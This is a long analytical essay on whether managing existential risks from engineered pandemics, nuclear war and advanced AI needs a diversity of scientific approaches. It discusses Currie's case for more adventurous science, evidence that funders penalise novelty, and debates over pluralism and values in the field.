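# Whether managing existential risks from technology requires a diversity of scientific approaches

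## What the question asks

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover. Several technologies may pose such risks. Someone could engineer a virus that spreads like measles and kills most of the people who catch it. Soot from cities burning in a nuclear war could dim the sun and ruin harvests worldwide. Developers could lose control of an AI system that outperforms people at nearly everything. Some researchers argue that people can manage such dangers only through a diversity of scientific approaches, because researchers who all work in the same way will make the same mistakes. Others answer that time, money and talent are short, and that a field which divides them among many approaches may solve nothing in time.

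The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. It covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent and drastic destruction of that life's potential for desirable development. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might therefore count, even if it killed no one. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), uses the same definition but reviews only scenarios that could end in extinction. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council, found several definitions in use but no settled one. They treat existential risks as the extreme end of a wider class, global catastrophic risks, which includes disasters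 that kill a tenth of the world's people but allow recovery.

### Why waiting for failures does not work

Most safety engineering relies on learning from accidents. When an airliner crashes, investigators recover the wreckage and find the cause, and regulators order a change to every aircraft of that type. Bostrom objects to relying on this method because an existential catastrophe leaves "no opportunity to learn from failure". People have to foresee the danger and get their precautions roughly right at the first attempt. Humanity has survived hundreds of thousands of years of asteroids and supervolcanoes, which is some evidence that they will not wipe it out in the next century, but it has no such record with engineered pathogens or advanced AI. Near misses and smaller accidents provide some evidence, but it is unclear how far their lessons apply to a disaster that people would not survive.

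Bostrom, drawing on work by the philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues, adds that the analyses people have to rely on instead can be wrong, and that for very improbable disasters this possibility can account for most of the risk. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a careful study puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the study contains a serious hidden flaw and the chance of catastrophe is really one in a hundred. The possible flaw then adds a risk of one in 100,000 (1/1,000 × 1/100), which is ten thousand times the study's estimate. Having the same experts check their work again in the same way may not reduce the chance of a mistake by much.

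### Approaches and blind spots

An approach is a way of investigating or solving a problem, including its methods, assumptions and standards of evidence. A blind spot is an error or hazard that everyone using a given approach would miss for the same reason.

Twelve laboratories could all use the same strain of mouse to test whether a modified virus might spread between people. If one mislabels a sample or another sets an incubator too warm, comparing results would expose the mistake, because the other laboratories would not repeat it. But if the mice lack a protein that the virus uses to enter human cells, the virus would fail to spread in every laboratory, and all twelve teams would wrongly conclude that it is harmless. A thirteenth team using the same mice would reach the same conclusion and make everyone more confident in it. A team that grew human airway tissue in a dish would discover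 that the virus can enter human cells. That team would have its own blind spot, because tissue in a dish does not cough or sneeze and so reveals little about how far a virus travels through the air.

The twelve laboratories lacked diversity of practice, meaning the range of approaches that a research community actually pursues, whatever its members' backgrounds or beliefs. More researchers or better ones would not have helped in this case if they too had worked only with the mice.

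Pluralism is the view that a community should deliberately maintain several approaches, institutions or value systems. *Rationally warranted promise* (2025) takes up the work of the philosopher Hasok Chang, who contrasts idly letting a hundred flowers bloom with "*actively* cultivating the other 99 flowers", which takes money and people. Chang's critics ask how a pluralist would exclude worthless approaches. The reply is that pluralism determines how many approaches to support and leaves the choice of which ones to some other principle. That is a fair division of the problem, but it means that anyone defending a particular spread of research cannot appeal to pluralism alone and also needs a way to tell a promising unorthodox approach from a hopeless one.

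### Five things that can vary

Arguments for diversity often slide between different things that a community might have more of. At least five need separating.

Methods are the most concrete kind of scientific approach. Sundaram and Mani list several methods that existential risk researchers now use, including structured questioning of experts, scenario building, and horizon-scanning, which is an organised search for early signs of new hazards.

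Theories guide what people look for. A researcher who pictures catastrophe as a single sudden event will search for triggers, while one who pictures it as slow decay will search for weaknesses in food supply or government. Theories of intelligence have a similar effect. According to *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025), people who regard intelligence as one general capacity tend to worry about a superintelligent agent with a unified goal, and people who regard it as many separate capacities rank the dangers differently. Theory influences this ranking but does not fully determine it, since many researchers take both sorts of danger seriously.

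A discipline combines methods and theories with training and a set of journals. Philosophers did much of the early work on existential risk, and climate scientists, lawyers and political scientists have since joined them. Researchers from different disciplines do not always use different methods. For example, an economist and an epidemiologist may use the same kind of statistical model.

Institutions include universities, companies, government agencies and their funders. Authors in the United States and Britain account for about 65 per cent of the publications that Sundaram and Mani found in Scopus, a large index of academic work, and authors in Africa for about 1 per cent. They warn that Scopus misses a good deal, because much of the field's writing circulates in reports, online forums and shared documents. Two university centres, at Oxford and Cambridge, drove much of the field's growth,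 and the Oxford centre has since closed. Counting institutions can overstate their diversity, because ten institutes that apply to the same foundation for money may all propose what that foundation likes.

Values are the hardest to treat as a scientific matter, but they are part of the definition of existential risk. Bostrom's definition depends on what counts as "desirable" development, and people disagree about that. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp object that any definition in terms of lost value ties the field to one group's value system. They would separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society.

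A research community can have a lot of one kind of diversity and little of another. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field's publications and, according to Sundaram and Mani, sorted them into ten clusters, from AI and pandemics to food security. These clusters cover a wide range of subjects, but a field could study ten hazards and use the same approach for all of them, such as polling experts.

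A community's character also differs from that of its members. Currie makes this point about creativity in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* (2019), where a group's creativity means the likelihood that its members will between them explore a wide range of solutions. Thirty researchers who each know one technique and refuse to learn another form a diverse group if their techniques all differ, even though each person is narrow. If thirty researchers from thirty countries, with different politics and first languages, all run the same computer model, they have almost no diversity of practice.

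The second group is plausible. Machine learning employs people from all over the world, yet *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) warns that the field's convergence on one family of methods crowds out alternatives that might have served as a check. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) lists age, gender, political ideology and geographic location among the valuable kinds of pluralism, alongside research disciplines and professional sectors. This list mixes variety in people with variety in practice. Variety in people may well produce variety in practice, since people with different backgrounds tend to start from different assumptions, but training or funding can cancel this effect.

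### What "necessary" can mean

Much of the disagreement about whether managing existential risk *requires* diversity comes from three readings of that word.

On the strict reading, "requires" means that nobody can manage these risks at all without a diversity of scientific approaches. This is a very strong claim, because it would be false if people had brought even one such risk under control with a single approach.

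On the best-odds reading, some diverse community would have a better chance of avoiding catastrophe than any uniform one with the same people, money and time. Suppose that the best single approach would give humanity a 90 per cent chance of getting through the century and the best mixture would give 95. Then the strict reading is probably false, depending on what counts as managing a risk, but the best-odds reading is true and important. If the mixture would give only 90.1 per cent, the best-odds reading is still true, but the advantage is too small to measure.

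On the conditional reading, diversity helps under certain conditions, probably when the evidence is too thin to identify the best approach, the available approaches fail for different reasons, and there is time to try several. Someone can accept this and still favour concentrating on fewer approaches where those conditions do not hold.

Most authors who argue for diversity defend the best-odds or the conditional reading, but often use the language of the strict one. Currie writes that creative communities are "necessary for progress" in some contexts, including existential risk, but also allows that a cautious search close to known solutions is sometimes exactly what science needs. The *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (2023), by Gideon Futerman and seventeen other researchers, also calls pluralism necessary. It argues that it is prudent to "hedge our bets" when evidence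 is sparse, and that the benefits of pluralism justify the time and money spent and the loss of unity. These are reasons to think diversity is worthwhile. If it were strictly necessary, it would not need this defence, because there would be no alternative to weigh it against.

A historical case in which a narrow, well-organised effort worked counts strongly against the strict reading, but it counts little against the looser, conditional reading unless the case also met the conditions.

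### The case for coordination

Many people who take existential risk just as seriously think researchers should coordinate on a few approaches. Able researchers are scarce, and those who work on a weak idea are not working on a strong one. Bostrom, writing about charity in general, remarks that altruism is too scarce to spread over projects of middling effect, and the same reasoning applies within a field. Some problems seem to need many people working together. A large experiment, or a long proof that builds on shared foundations, gains little from twenty groups that each do a twentieth of it in a different way. Having many independent groups can also be dangerous, because if each decides for itself whether a hazardous experiment is safe, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Bostrom notes that giving up a dangerous line of research may require every state to take part, because one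 defector could undo the benefit.

None of this commits a person to a single approach for every task. Bostrom suggests that the cheapest way to reduce existential risk at present may be to fund the analysis of a wide range of risks and possible responses. He also wants humanity to be able to mount a strong, globally coordinated response when necessary. A person can consistently want researchers to study the dangers in many different ways and want one agreed plan for acting on them. The sharper disagreement is about research that aims at a solution, where a community has to decide how long to keep funding the approaches that look second best.

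### Where the debate arose

Philosophers of science have debated whether science needs a diversity of approaches since the 1970s, though not in connection with human extinction. Paul Feyerabend argued in 1975 that any single prescribed method would hold science back, using Galileo's defence of a moving Earth as his main case. In 1977, Thomas Kuhn praised disagreement among scientists because it leads them to explore rival theories. From about 1990, others turned such ideas into mathematical models of how a scientific community should divide its labour.

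Researchers at or close to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge began applying the argument to existential risk around 2018. In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) introduced a set of papers that came largely from the centre's first conference. They noted that there is little data on existential risks and few past events to learn from, and warned that too strong a focus on some kinds of risk "potentially blinds us to others". They did not think that attention to one kind had to come at the expense of another. In *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022), Lalitha Sundaram, Matthijs Maas and S. J. Beard asked how diverse the field was and whether it could still pursue a coherent scientific approach.

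A similar argument has since developed in AI research, where computing power is often scarce. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) proposes spreading that power more evenly over different goals and approaches, instead of devoting most of it to artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people across the full range of intellectual work.

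## Why existential risk may call for more adventurous science

One of the most detailed arguments from the Cambridge work concerns the rewards that shape what scientists choose to study. Currie, a philosopher of science then at the centre, circulated it in 2018 and published it in 2019.

1. A research community can look for answers close to what it already believes, or it can search widely.
2. The way modern science hires, funds and publishes researchers favours staying close.
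3. Existential risks are problems on which a community will make progress only if it searches widely.
4. A community's incentives ought to fit the problem it is working on.
5. So science is badly set up to study existential risk, and its incentives should change.

Researchers have since gathered good evidence that funders favour safe projects, though the effect looks smaller than readers of Currie might expect. The claim that existential risks demand a wide search has less support, and the argument depends on it more.

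### Cold and hot searches

Currie borrows the words "cold" and "hot" from physics, where cold molecules move slowly and hot ones move in erratic bounds. In a cold search, researchers work methodically through solutions close to the ones they already expect to succeed, while in a hot search they leap to distant ones. Someone who sees the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 will probably guess that 9 comes next. A hotter searcher might try 11, since the numbers could be 1 followed by the odd primes, or 2, since they could be the first decimal digits of 359/2645. Both answers fit the sequence and seem distant only because of what people expect from sequences, so an idea that is distant for one researcher may be close for another.

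Both kinds of search have drawbacks. In experiments that Currie cites, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and colleagues found that young children usually solve problems less efficiently than adults but do better than them when the answer follows an unusual pattern. Computer scientists describe a similar trade-off between exploration (trying uncertain options to learn about them) and exploitation (using the option that currently looks best).

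Currie judges a population's creativity by how widely its members are likely to search collectively, so a community of cautious specialists can be creative if their starting points are different enough. Without a record of what has already been tried, even bold researchers can collectively fail to search widely.

Currie uses research on the dinosaur family tree as an example of a field that warmed up. For more than a century, palaeontologists divided dinosaurs into two groups by hip shape, the "bird-hipped" Ornithischia and the "lizard-hipped" Saurischia, and assigned each early dinosaur they found to one or the other. In 2017 Matthew Baron and two colleagues re-examined a wide range of anatomical features and obtained a tree with a different basic split. Critics ran their own analysis and recovered the old tree, but the data supported it too weakly to distinguish it from the new one. Palaeontologists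 could now take seriously many hypotheses that the old division had excluded.

The example illustrates the idea but also complicates the argument. Baron's team opened up the field by methodically comparing anatomy, which sounds more like a cold search than a leap. They also published the work in *Nature*, one of the most prestigious journals in science, so the existing system of rewards did not prevent this shift.

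### The case that science has grown cautious

Many of Currie's reasons for thinking that modern science favours cold searches come from another philosopher, Stanford. In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015), Stanford argues that three changes in how scientists make their living have left them less able to come up with fundamentally new theories.

Until the middle of the nineteenth century, few researchers made a living from research. Charles Darwin was a gentleman amateur and Gregor Mendel was a monk, so neither stood to lose a salary by pursuing an idea that others thought foolish. When research became a profession, a scientist's livelihood came to depend on the opinion of other scientists.

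After the Second World War, governments began funding academic research through competitive grants for particular projects. Stanford regards this as a sharper break, because scientists now had to convince their peers before doing the work as well as after. The physicist Luis Alvarez, who had built a large and successful particle detector, believed that a panel of fellow scientists would have rejected the project.

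Laboratories also grew. The head of a large laboratory who pursues an unorthodox idea risks the careers of everyone who works there, and the junior researchers have little say. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of life sciences research, the median age at which researchers with PhDs won their first major grant rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Researchers under 40 won more than half of the competitive awards in 1980 but fewer than 17 per cent in 2003.

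Currie adds several pressures from academic life. Only three or four in every hundred British PhD students will get a permanent university post, so most young scientists cannot risk a project that may yield nothing. A discipline's leading journals prefer work on its core questions, and researchers who combine disciplines tend to end up in less prestigious journals. Training teaches students which questions their colleagues consider legitimate. Scientists can also fall into what the philosopher Huw Price calls reputation traps, where they lose standing merely by giving a disreputable idea a fair hearing.

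These penalties could matter for existential risk even if no new theory were needed. A biologist who warns that a colleague's technique could cause a catastrophe may scare researchers and funding away from the whole field and harm their own career. That gives the biologist a reason to keep quiet about a hazard that is already apparent.

Most of this is plausible history rather than measurement. The age of grant winners may have risen because training takes longer or because the scientific workforce has aged, and a 42-year-old does not necessarily propose less adventurous projects than a 36-year-old. Stanford quotes many eminent scientists who criticize peer review, but concedes that any system for sharing out scarce money will produce complaints. Stanford therefore gives more weight to the same criticism from former heads of the funding agencies. Stanford also thinks today's scientific communities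 are almost certainly better than earlier ones at testing and applying theories, and worse only at thinking of new ones.

Some caution may also come from research itself. *Two conceptions of the sources of conservatism in scientific research* (Bedessem, 2019) distinguishes sources inherent to research from external ones, such as economic pressure. A palaeontologist who has spent ten years learning to interpret hip bones will probably keep studying them under any grant system. New incentives would not remove this kind of caution.

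### What the funding data show

When Currie wrote, there were few good data on whether funders penalise novelty, but there are now many more. In *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda*, Franzoni and Veugelers (2025) review eight studies of funders in the United States and Europe and conclude that unconventional projects, and researchers with a record of unconventional work, consistently do worse when competing for funding.

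The largest body of data comes from the NIH. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined more than 100,000 renewal cycles of its standard grant between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk-taking in four ways, including how far the work departed from the investigator's earlier research. The NIH renewed riskier grants less often on all four measures, and the penalty was larger for new investigators. Franzoni and Veugelers put the drop in the renewal rate at 4 to 9.5 per cent.

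The European Union set up the European Research Council to fund high-risk research, but applicants with a history of very novel papers were less likely to win its grants. The disadvantage was greatest for early-career applicants, except those at top institutions. Junior researchers who lost then cut back on novel work, perhaps to prepare a safer application for the next round. This comes close to directly showing Currie's mechanism, in which people learn what the system rewards and adjust.

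The effect is not always easy to find. Feliciani, Franzoni and two colleagues studied ten years of proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores, but after the panels had met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win than conventional ones with the same score and budget in the same call. The average success rate was 21.4 per cent, so novelty reduced an applicant's chances by 7 to 9 per cent. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024), which also uses the foundation's data, reports no statistical link between novelty and funding. The results may differ because only the first study matched proposals so closely. Even if the first result is right, most novel proposals that would have won without the penalty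 still win.

Journals seem to behave differently from funders. *Is novel research worth doing?*, by Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, looked for the same bias against novelty in peer review at 49 journals. It covered more than 27,000 manuscripts in biology and physics, according to the University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don’t show bias against novelty* (2022). More novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted than less novel ones, even when reviewers were similarly enthusiastic about both. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024), a review, cites theoretical work that offers a possible reason. Grant applicants need promising early data to support a hypothesis, which favours safe ideas, whereas authors of papers already have their results. Scientists may also abandon their strangest projects long before they have a manuscript to submit.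 Currie lists peer review in both funding and publishing as a source of conservatism, but the evidence for this is much stronger for funding.

The size and length of grants appear to have only small effects on the kind of research scientists choose. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked a national sample of American professors how a hypothetical grant of random size and duration would change their research. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Larger grants led professors towards expanding existing projects, while smaller grants led them towards work further from their own. A grant 15 to 30 per cent larger or longer changed the probability of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Professors might respond differently to real grants, but these results suggest that lengthening grants from four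 years to five would do little to make a field more adventurous.

Most of these studies concern large funders of biomedical or general science. Existential risk researchers rely less on journals, and a philanthropic foundation with unusual priorities could support ideas that no NIH panel would fund. The evidence therefore supports Currie's claim about science in general, but it is unclear how far the claim applies to existential risk research, the field the argument is meant to help.

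### Whether existential risks demand hot searches

Currie gives four features of a typical existential risk, and they do not all support the same conclusion.

Many of the events that existential risk researchers study would be unprecedented, so there is no set of past cases from which to build a theory. Currie compares these researchers with palaeontologists and archaeologists, who also have limited evidence and cannot rerun the events they study. In Currie's view, these scientists succeed because they are "methodological omnivores". They build tools for each case, use evidence from any technique that provides it, and tell speculative stories that suggest new things to check. This is a good argument for using many methods. But new fossils may refute a palaeontologist's speculation, while less evidence will turn up to refute bad ideas about a future event such as a pandemic, so those ideas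 can last longer.

The systems involved are also hard to isolate. Currie calls them "wild", meaning that their parts affect one another and outside shocks keep disturbing them. An extreme solar flare might knock out satellites, and the effects on trade, transport, health and politics would influence one another. No single discipline covers all of this, but each specialist might contribute through cold work. For instance, estimating how much soot from burning cities would reach the upper atmosphere may take years of small improvements to one kind of climate model.

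Researchers also do not know which hazards exist. This is the strongest of the four reasons, because there is little ground for assuming that undiscovered hazards resemble known ones. Currie observes that when people know almost nothing about the space they are searching, large jumps may be no riskier than small steps. People looking for hazards also need broad coverage more than a single brilliant find, since an area they skip may contain a deadly hazard. This reasoning is weaker once a hazard is known and the task is to find a remedy. If virologists have identified a dangerous virus and already have a partly effective vaccine, methodically varying it may be the best use of the next six months.

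The last feature is public sensitivity, which seems to count against hot searches. Human extinction attracts headlines, politicians may overreact to an early and mistaken warning, and the public may stop listening after several false alarms. Currie concludes that researchers must communicate with care, and also lists public attention among the things that make scientists conservative. A field that tries more long shots will be wrong more often, so public sensitivity is a reason to be careful about which ones to announce.

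Currie describes the study of existential risk as a "crisis discipline", a term the biologist Michael Soulé applied to conservation biology in 1985. People in such disciplines have to give advice before they are comfortable with the evidence. Currie takes this as a reason to draw on many kinds of expertise. But a crisis also limits the time for exploring methods, and close to a deadline it may be better to use the best one available than to look for a better one.

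The argument also goes further than these features require. At most they show that the community as a whole should cover a wide space. By Currie's own definition, it could do so with cautious people from many fields. A funder who brought together an epidemiologist, a crop disease specialist and a historian of famine, each doing conventional work, might get a creative population without persuading any of them to take a professional risk.

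### Creative search and chaotic search

Currie admits that a creative search differs from a chaotic one, and that the definition is "not obviously sensitive" to the difference. A team that picked its hypotheses at random would explore a very wide space. Good researchers who make leaps also have a sense of which strange ideas might work, which the likelihood of covering distance does not capture.

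Schneider (2020), in *Creativity in the social epistemology of science*, raises a related objection based on remarks by the physicist Carlo Rovelli. In 2018 Rovelli complained that too many theoretical physicists had adopted a "why not?" attitude, in which any idea deserves attention until someone refutes it. He thinks this has produced much useless work, and that the major advances in physics came from people who took existing knowledge very seriously. If he is right, theoretical physics has been searching hotly and is worse off for it. Schneider concludes that the relationship between creativity, conservatism and the health of a science is not yet well understood.

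Some of the data Franzoni and Veugelers collect support Rovelli's side. One study found that the impact of new research falls steeply the further scientists move from their previous work, and that this penalty seems to have grown over time. Another found that the most cited papers combine mostly conventional sources with a few unusual ones. However, papers that join previously unconnected areas of literature are cited more on average, though they are also more likely to receive few citations or none. Citations are a poor guide to whether research makes anyone safer, but the pattern suggests that distance from earlier work is not a good target on its own.

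Currie's framework allows a reply, because it doesn't recommend hot searches for every science. Physicists can build on precise theories and a huge stock of measurements, which students of existential risk lack. Rovelli could therefore be right about physics and Currie right about existential risk. This reply saves Currie's argument but makes it depend even more on the claim that existential risk is the right kind of case for hot searches.

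Later work by Currie bears indirectly on the objection. In *Creativity Without Agency*, Currie and Turner (2022) argue that evolution has much of what people value in creativity even though no mind directs it. Evolution produces many useless variants, which natural selection removes. By analogy, a research community might tolerate fairly random leaps if it could discard the failures quickly and easily. Existential risk researchers often cannot do this, because decisively testing an idea about extinction would mean risking extinction.

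### Incentives that fit the problem

Currie calls a scientific community "well-adapted" when its incentives promote the results that people want, given the conditions it works under. This differs from what the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls well-ordered science, in which informed deliberation about values, costs and prospects determines which questions scientists pursue. Science can be well-ordered without being well-adapted. For example, a government might decide, after informed deliberation, to make unknown biological hazards its top research priority. If it then required every applicant to supply preliminary data and a schedule of expected findings, it would mostly receive proposals about known hazards.

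This idea is useful, and it is compatible with a well-adapted community searching coldly on many problems. But to apply it, a funder has to know how much hot searching a problem calls for, and Currie offers no measure. Currie judges present-day science "far too skewed towards productivity" for existential risk but estimates neither the current balance nor the right one. A funder who accepted every premise would still not know whether to reserve 5 or 50 per cent of a budget for long shots.

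Currie does not name a tested reform either. The paper mentions a few experiments, such as journals that publish any methodologically sound result, and leaves the rest to later research. Currie adds that trials should include safety nets for the scientists whose careers they put at risk. Stanford suggests a mixture of funding methods, including prizes and fellowships that support people instead of projects, and accepts that funders would then pay for more work that achieves nothing.

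The evidence on such reforms is encouraging but thin. Scientists with long-term fellowships from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute produced more hits and more flops than comparable NIH grantees, but the institute may have picked bolder people. Between 1990 and 2006, the US National Science Foundation let its programme directors fund exploratory projects without outside review. Evaluators judged the scheme highly successful, yet the directors spent only a small part of the available money. Franzoni and Veugelers also describe computer simulations in which the penalty on novelty fell when each panellist had a "golden ticket" to approve one proposal alone, and in some cases when funders held a partial lottery.

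Funders could also change how they combine reviewers' scores. The NIH relies mainly on the average, so a proposal that everyone quite likes beats one that half the panel loves and the other half hates. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked experienced biomedical researchers to choose between projects with different sets of scores. The researchers preferred some disagreement among reviewers, and this preference was strongest among those closest to a project's subject. Using these experts' preferences would have reversed about one funding decision in ten. The study doesn't show whether the divisive projects would have turned out better.

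Franzoni and Veugelers think it is unclear whether more openness to novel proposals would produce more breakthroughs. The uncertainty is even greater for existential risk, because a breakthrough there might mean that a disaster never happens.

Currie's argument supports the conditional reading of "necessary", most strongly where researchers don't know which hazards exist, can discard bad ideas with little loss, and have time to look around. Funders therefore have good reason to pay for a wide search when they want to know what could go wrong, but much less when they already know the danger and have a promising remedy. The argument does not establish the strict reading, on which nobody can manage existential risks without a diversity of approaches, because it does not rule out a cautious community finding an adequate answer among familiar approaches. Nor does it establish the best-odds reading,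 which would require some comparison between diverse and uniform communities with the same resources.

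## Whether a field needs many viewpoints and values

Currie traced the caution of modern science to how it rewards people. Other critics of existential risk research worry more about what the researchers believe. In their view, the field's founders defined its basic terms according to one contested view of a good future, and most later researchers have kept that view. These critics want researchers with different values as well as different methods. Each demand needs its own argument. The best-known mathematical argument for diversity supports varied methods under certain conditions, but it assumes that everyone has the same values.

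### The techno-utopian approach

*Democratising Risk* contains the fullest version of this criticism. Carla Zoe Cremer wrote it with Luke Kemp when she was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and he was at the Cambridge centre. They call the field's original and most influential framework the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it from Bostrom's early papers to popular books such as Toby Ord's *The Precipice*.

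The approach combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists value exploring ways of living beyond present human biology, such as far longer lives or digital minds. Total utilitarians think the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall, so they favour a future with more happy people. Strong longtermists think people should often choose whatever has the best effects on the very distant future. Cremer and Kemp accept that not every author in this tradition holds all three beliefs.

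Together, these beliefs can make present problems look tiny. One low estimate that Cremer and Kemp cite puts the number of future people at 10<sup>16</sup>, even if humanity never leaves Earth. By that estimate, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth ten billion lives on average (10<sup>16</sup> × 1/1,000,000), more than the number of people alive today.

Cremer has said that she and Kemp agree with parts of each of these beliefs, and they do not argue that the beliefs are false. They object that a small group's values influence what should be a scientific assessment. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. In the World Transhumanist Association's 2007 survey of its members, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. Neither survey shows the wider public's views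 on the distant future, and Cremer and Kemp call for more research on them.

They think the dominance of this approach distorts the study of risk in several ways. One concerns what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's categories of existential catastrophe include a permanent halt in technological progress, so a billion years of fair and sustainable life with today's technology would count as one, as would extinction in a nuclear war next year.

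This definition also gives anyone who accepts it a reason not to recommend giving up a major technology. Cremer and Kemp complain that the field's main texts treat technological progress as almost unstoppable, and that these texts propose reordering it so that protective inventions arrive before dangerous ones. They argue that states have shown restraint before. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supplies, but a 1976 treaty banning hostile uses of weather modification seems to have curtailed further research.

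Another complaint concerns methods. Much of the field starts from a list of hazards, such as asteroids and engineered viruses, and asks whether each could kill everyone. Climate scientists and disaster researchers also ask who is exposed to a hazard, how vulnerable they are, and whether the response could make matters worse. For example, governments might one day spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. This might look fairly safe if studied on its own, but if a war stopped the spraying for long enough, the warming it had masked would return very quickly. This criticism would apply equally if everyone in the field were a total utilitarian, so it supports a wider range of methods but not necessarily of values.

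Cremer and Kemp also fear that research on extinction could cause harm, because a government can use the threat of extinction to justify almost any emergency power. CSER (2024), the Cambridge centre, published a statement with historical examples. Eminent academics once warned that famines would kill hundreds of millions of people, or that humanity was "degenerating", and the campaigns that followed did great harm to people judged unfit to make their own reproductive choices. Both Kemp and Ord signed the statement, so the critics share at least this concern with some of the people they criticise.

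### How defenders answered

In a post introducing the paper *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that some senior scholars had tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Several grantmakers, including one at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field, replied publicly that they welcomed such criticism or would not hold it against anyone. Researchers who expect a penalty for criticism may still keep quiet, even if no funder would impose one.

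The best substantive reply was that very different moral views lead to similar priorities. A commenter on Cremer's post imagined someone who wants eight billion ordinary people to go on living on Earth for another 100,000 years, but who values each future generation at only 1 per cent of the present one. If people live for 80 years, there would be 1,250 successive generations in that time, and together they would count for more than twelve times as much as everyone alive now. This person isn't a transhumanist and heavily discounts the future, but would still want to spend a great deal on preventing extinction.

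This is a good answer about extinction, but it works less well for the choice of remedy. A transhumanist might regard a permanent ban on advanced AI as a terrible loss, while the person in the example might be happy with it.

Defenders also accused Cremer and Kemp of misreading Bostrom, who had argued that if some future invention made it easy to destroy civilisation, only extreme surveillance and policing might prevent disaster. The defenders pointed out that he presented this as a hypothesis and discussed how despots could abuse such a system. Cremer answered that what matters is how readers take the work, and that Bostrom had published it in a policy journal with a box listing its policy implications. Both points seem right. Cremer and Kemp should have reported his caveats more fully, but readers in government may still ignore them.

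*Remarks about longtermism* makes a related complaint about an essay by another critic, Émile Torres. The paper accuses Torres of confusing one brand of technological utopianism with longtermism as a whole, but grants that some early proponents overemphasized it.

Other readers thought the paper one-sided. It gave little space, for instance, to the case for developing protective technologies first. Cremer and Kemp also suggested that researchers might ignore risks below some threshold of probability, to keep enormous imagined stakes from dominating every decision. John Halstead, a researcher who has written on climate change, objected that such a threshold could also rule out voting, since in most American states the chance that one vote decides a presidential election is below one in ten million. Cremer and Kemp replied that they meant to list open questions and had taken no position on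 many of them. That is a fair defence of a research agenda, but it leaves them with less support for the claim that the field's existing methods are worse than the alternatives.

### Four reasons for pluralism

In May 2023 the Oxford and Cambridge centres held a workshop on pluralism, and some participants then wrote the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*. The eighteen signatories included Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute; Paul Edwards, who directed Stanford's existential risk initiative; Erica Thompson of University College London; and David Thorstad, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. They didn't all endorse every point, but they agreed on four reasons for wanting a more varied field.

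1. Evidence is sparse, so it is prudent to hedge by starting from several different assumptions.
2. People who disagree can make discoveries that none of them would have reached alone.
3. Reducing these risks takes politics, and a varied community can build wider coalitions.
4. Nobody knows which ethical theory is right, so people with different ethical views should be heard.

Hedging is a reason for a field to vary its assumptions and methods, but it only works if the resulting approaches fail for different reasons. Members of a political coalition need to agree on a policy, but not on the theory behind it. A utilitarian who counts future lives and a general who fears a rival's weapons could both support a ban on making viruses deadlier. But they could do so without working in the same research field, so the need for coalitions is a reason for researchers to seek allies more than to change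 how they do science.

Besides the loss of time, money and unity, the signatories accepted that the most influential people would have to give up some of their power and that the field would take longer to agree, including on its priorities. In an emergency, slower agreement could be the most serious of these drawbacks.

### Objections to the statement

The first commenter on the online version of the statement, Quinn, asked for lists of the neglected approaches that deserve another look and those that deserve to stay neglected. Gideon Futerman, the principal author, replied that the text had to be vague to win broad support and was meant to start a discussion. When pressed, Futerman gave examples. Researchers could start from people's vulnerability instead of hazards, map how one failure leads to another, or study the organisations that produce the most risk and how to reduce their power.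 Futerman also guessed that if the field had discussed geoengineering and AI together, it would have considered pausing AI development much earlier.

These suggestions are useful, but they were Futerman's own, and the statement gives no rule for choosing among them. It names disciplines that deserve more attention, such as anthropology and political science, but not what should receive less, which a funder with a fixed budget also needs to know.

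Halstead objected on political grounds, arguing that "differences are a strength", taken literally, implies that the field should recruit more homophobes and more people who want China to invade Taiwan. Since the signatories plainly don't want that, Halstead concluded that they favoured only the kinds of diversity that the political left already values, and that the statement had no substance without a criterion for good and bad diversity. Halstead also opposed considering demographics in hiring.

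Futerman denied any such aim and pointed to the range of signatories. Futerman agreed that people on the right should take part, suggested a theory of existential risk based on the conservative thinker Edmund Burke, and thought a single left-right scale was too crude. Futerman thought the community could exclude racists because they would drive other people away and prevent good work, but otherwise expected it to negotiate its boundaries as it grew.

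Halstead was right that the statement needs a criterion, but a call for diversity can be meaningful without one. A field could sensibly decide that it needs more disaster researchers before it has worked out a general theory of whom to exclude.

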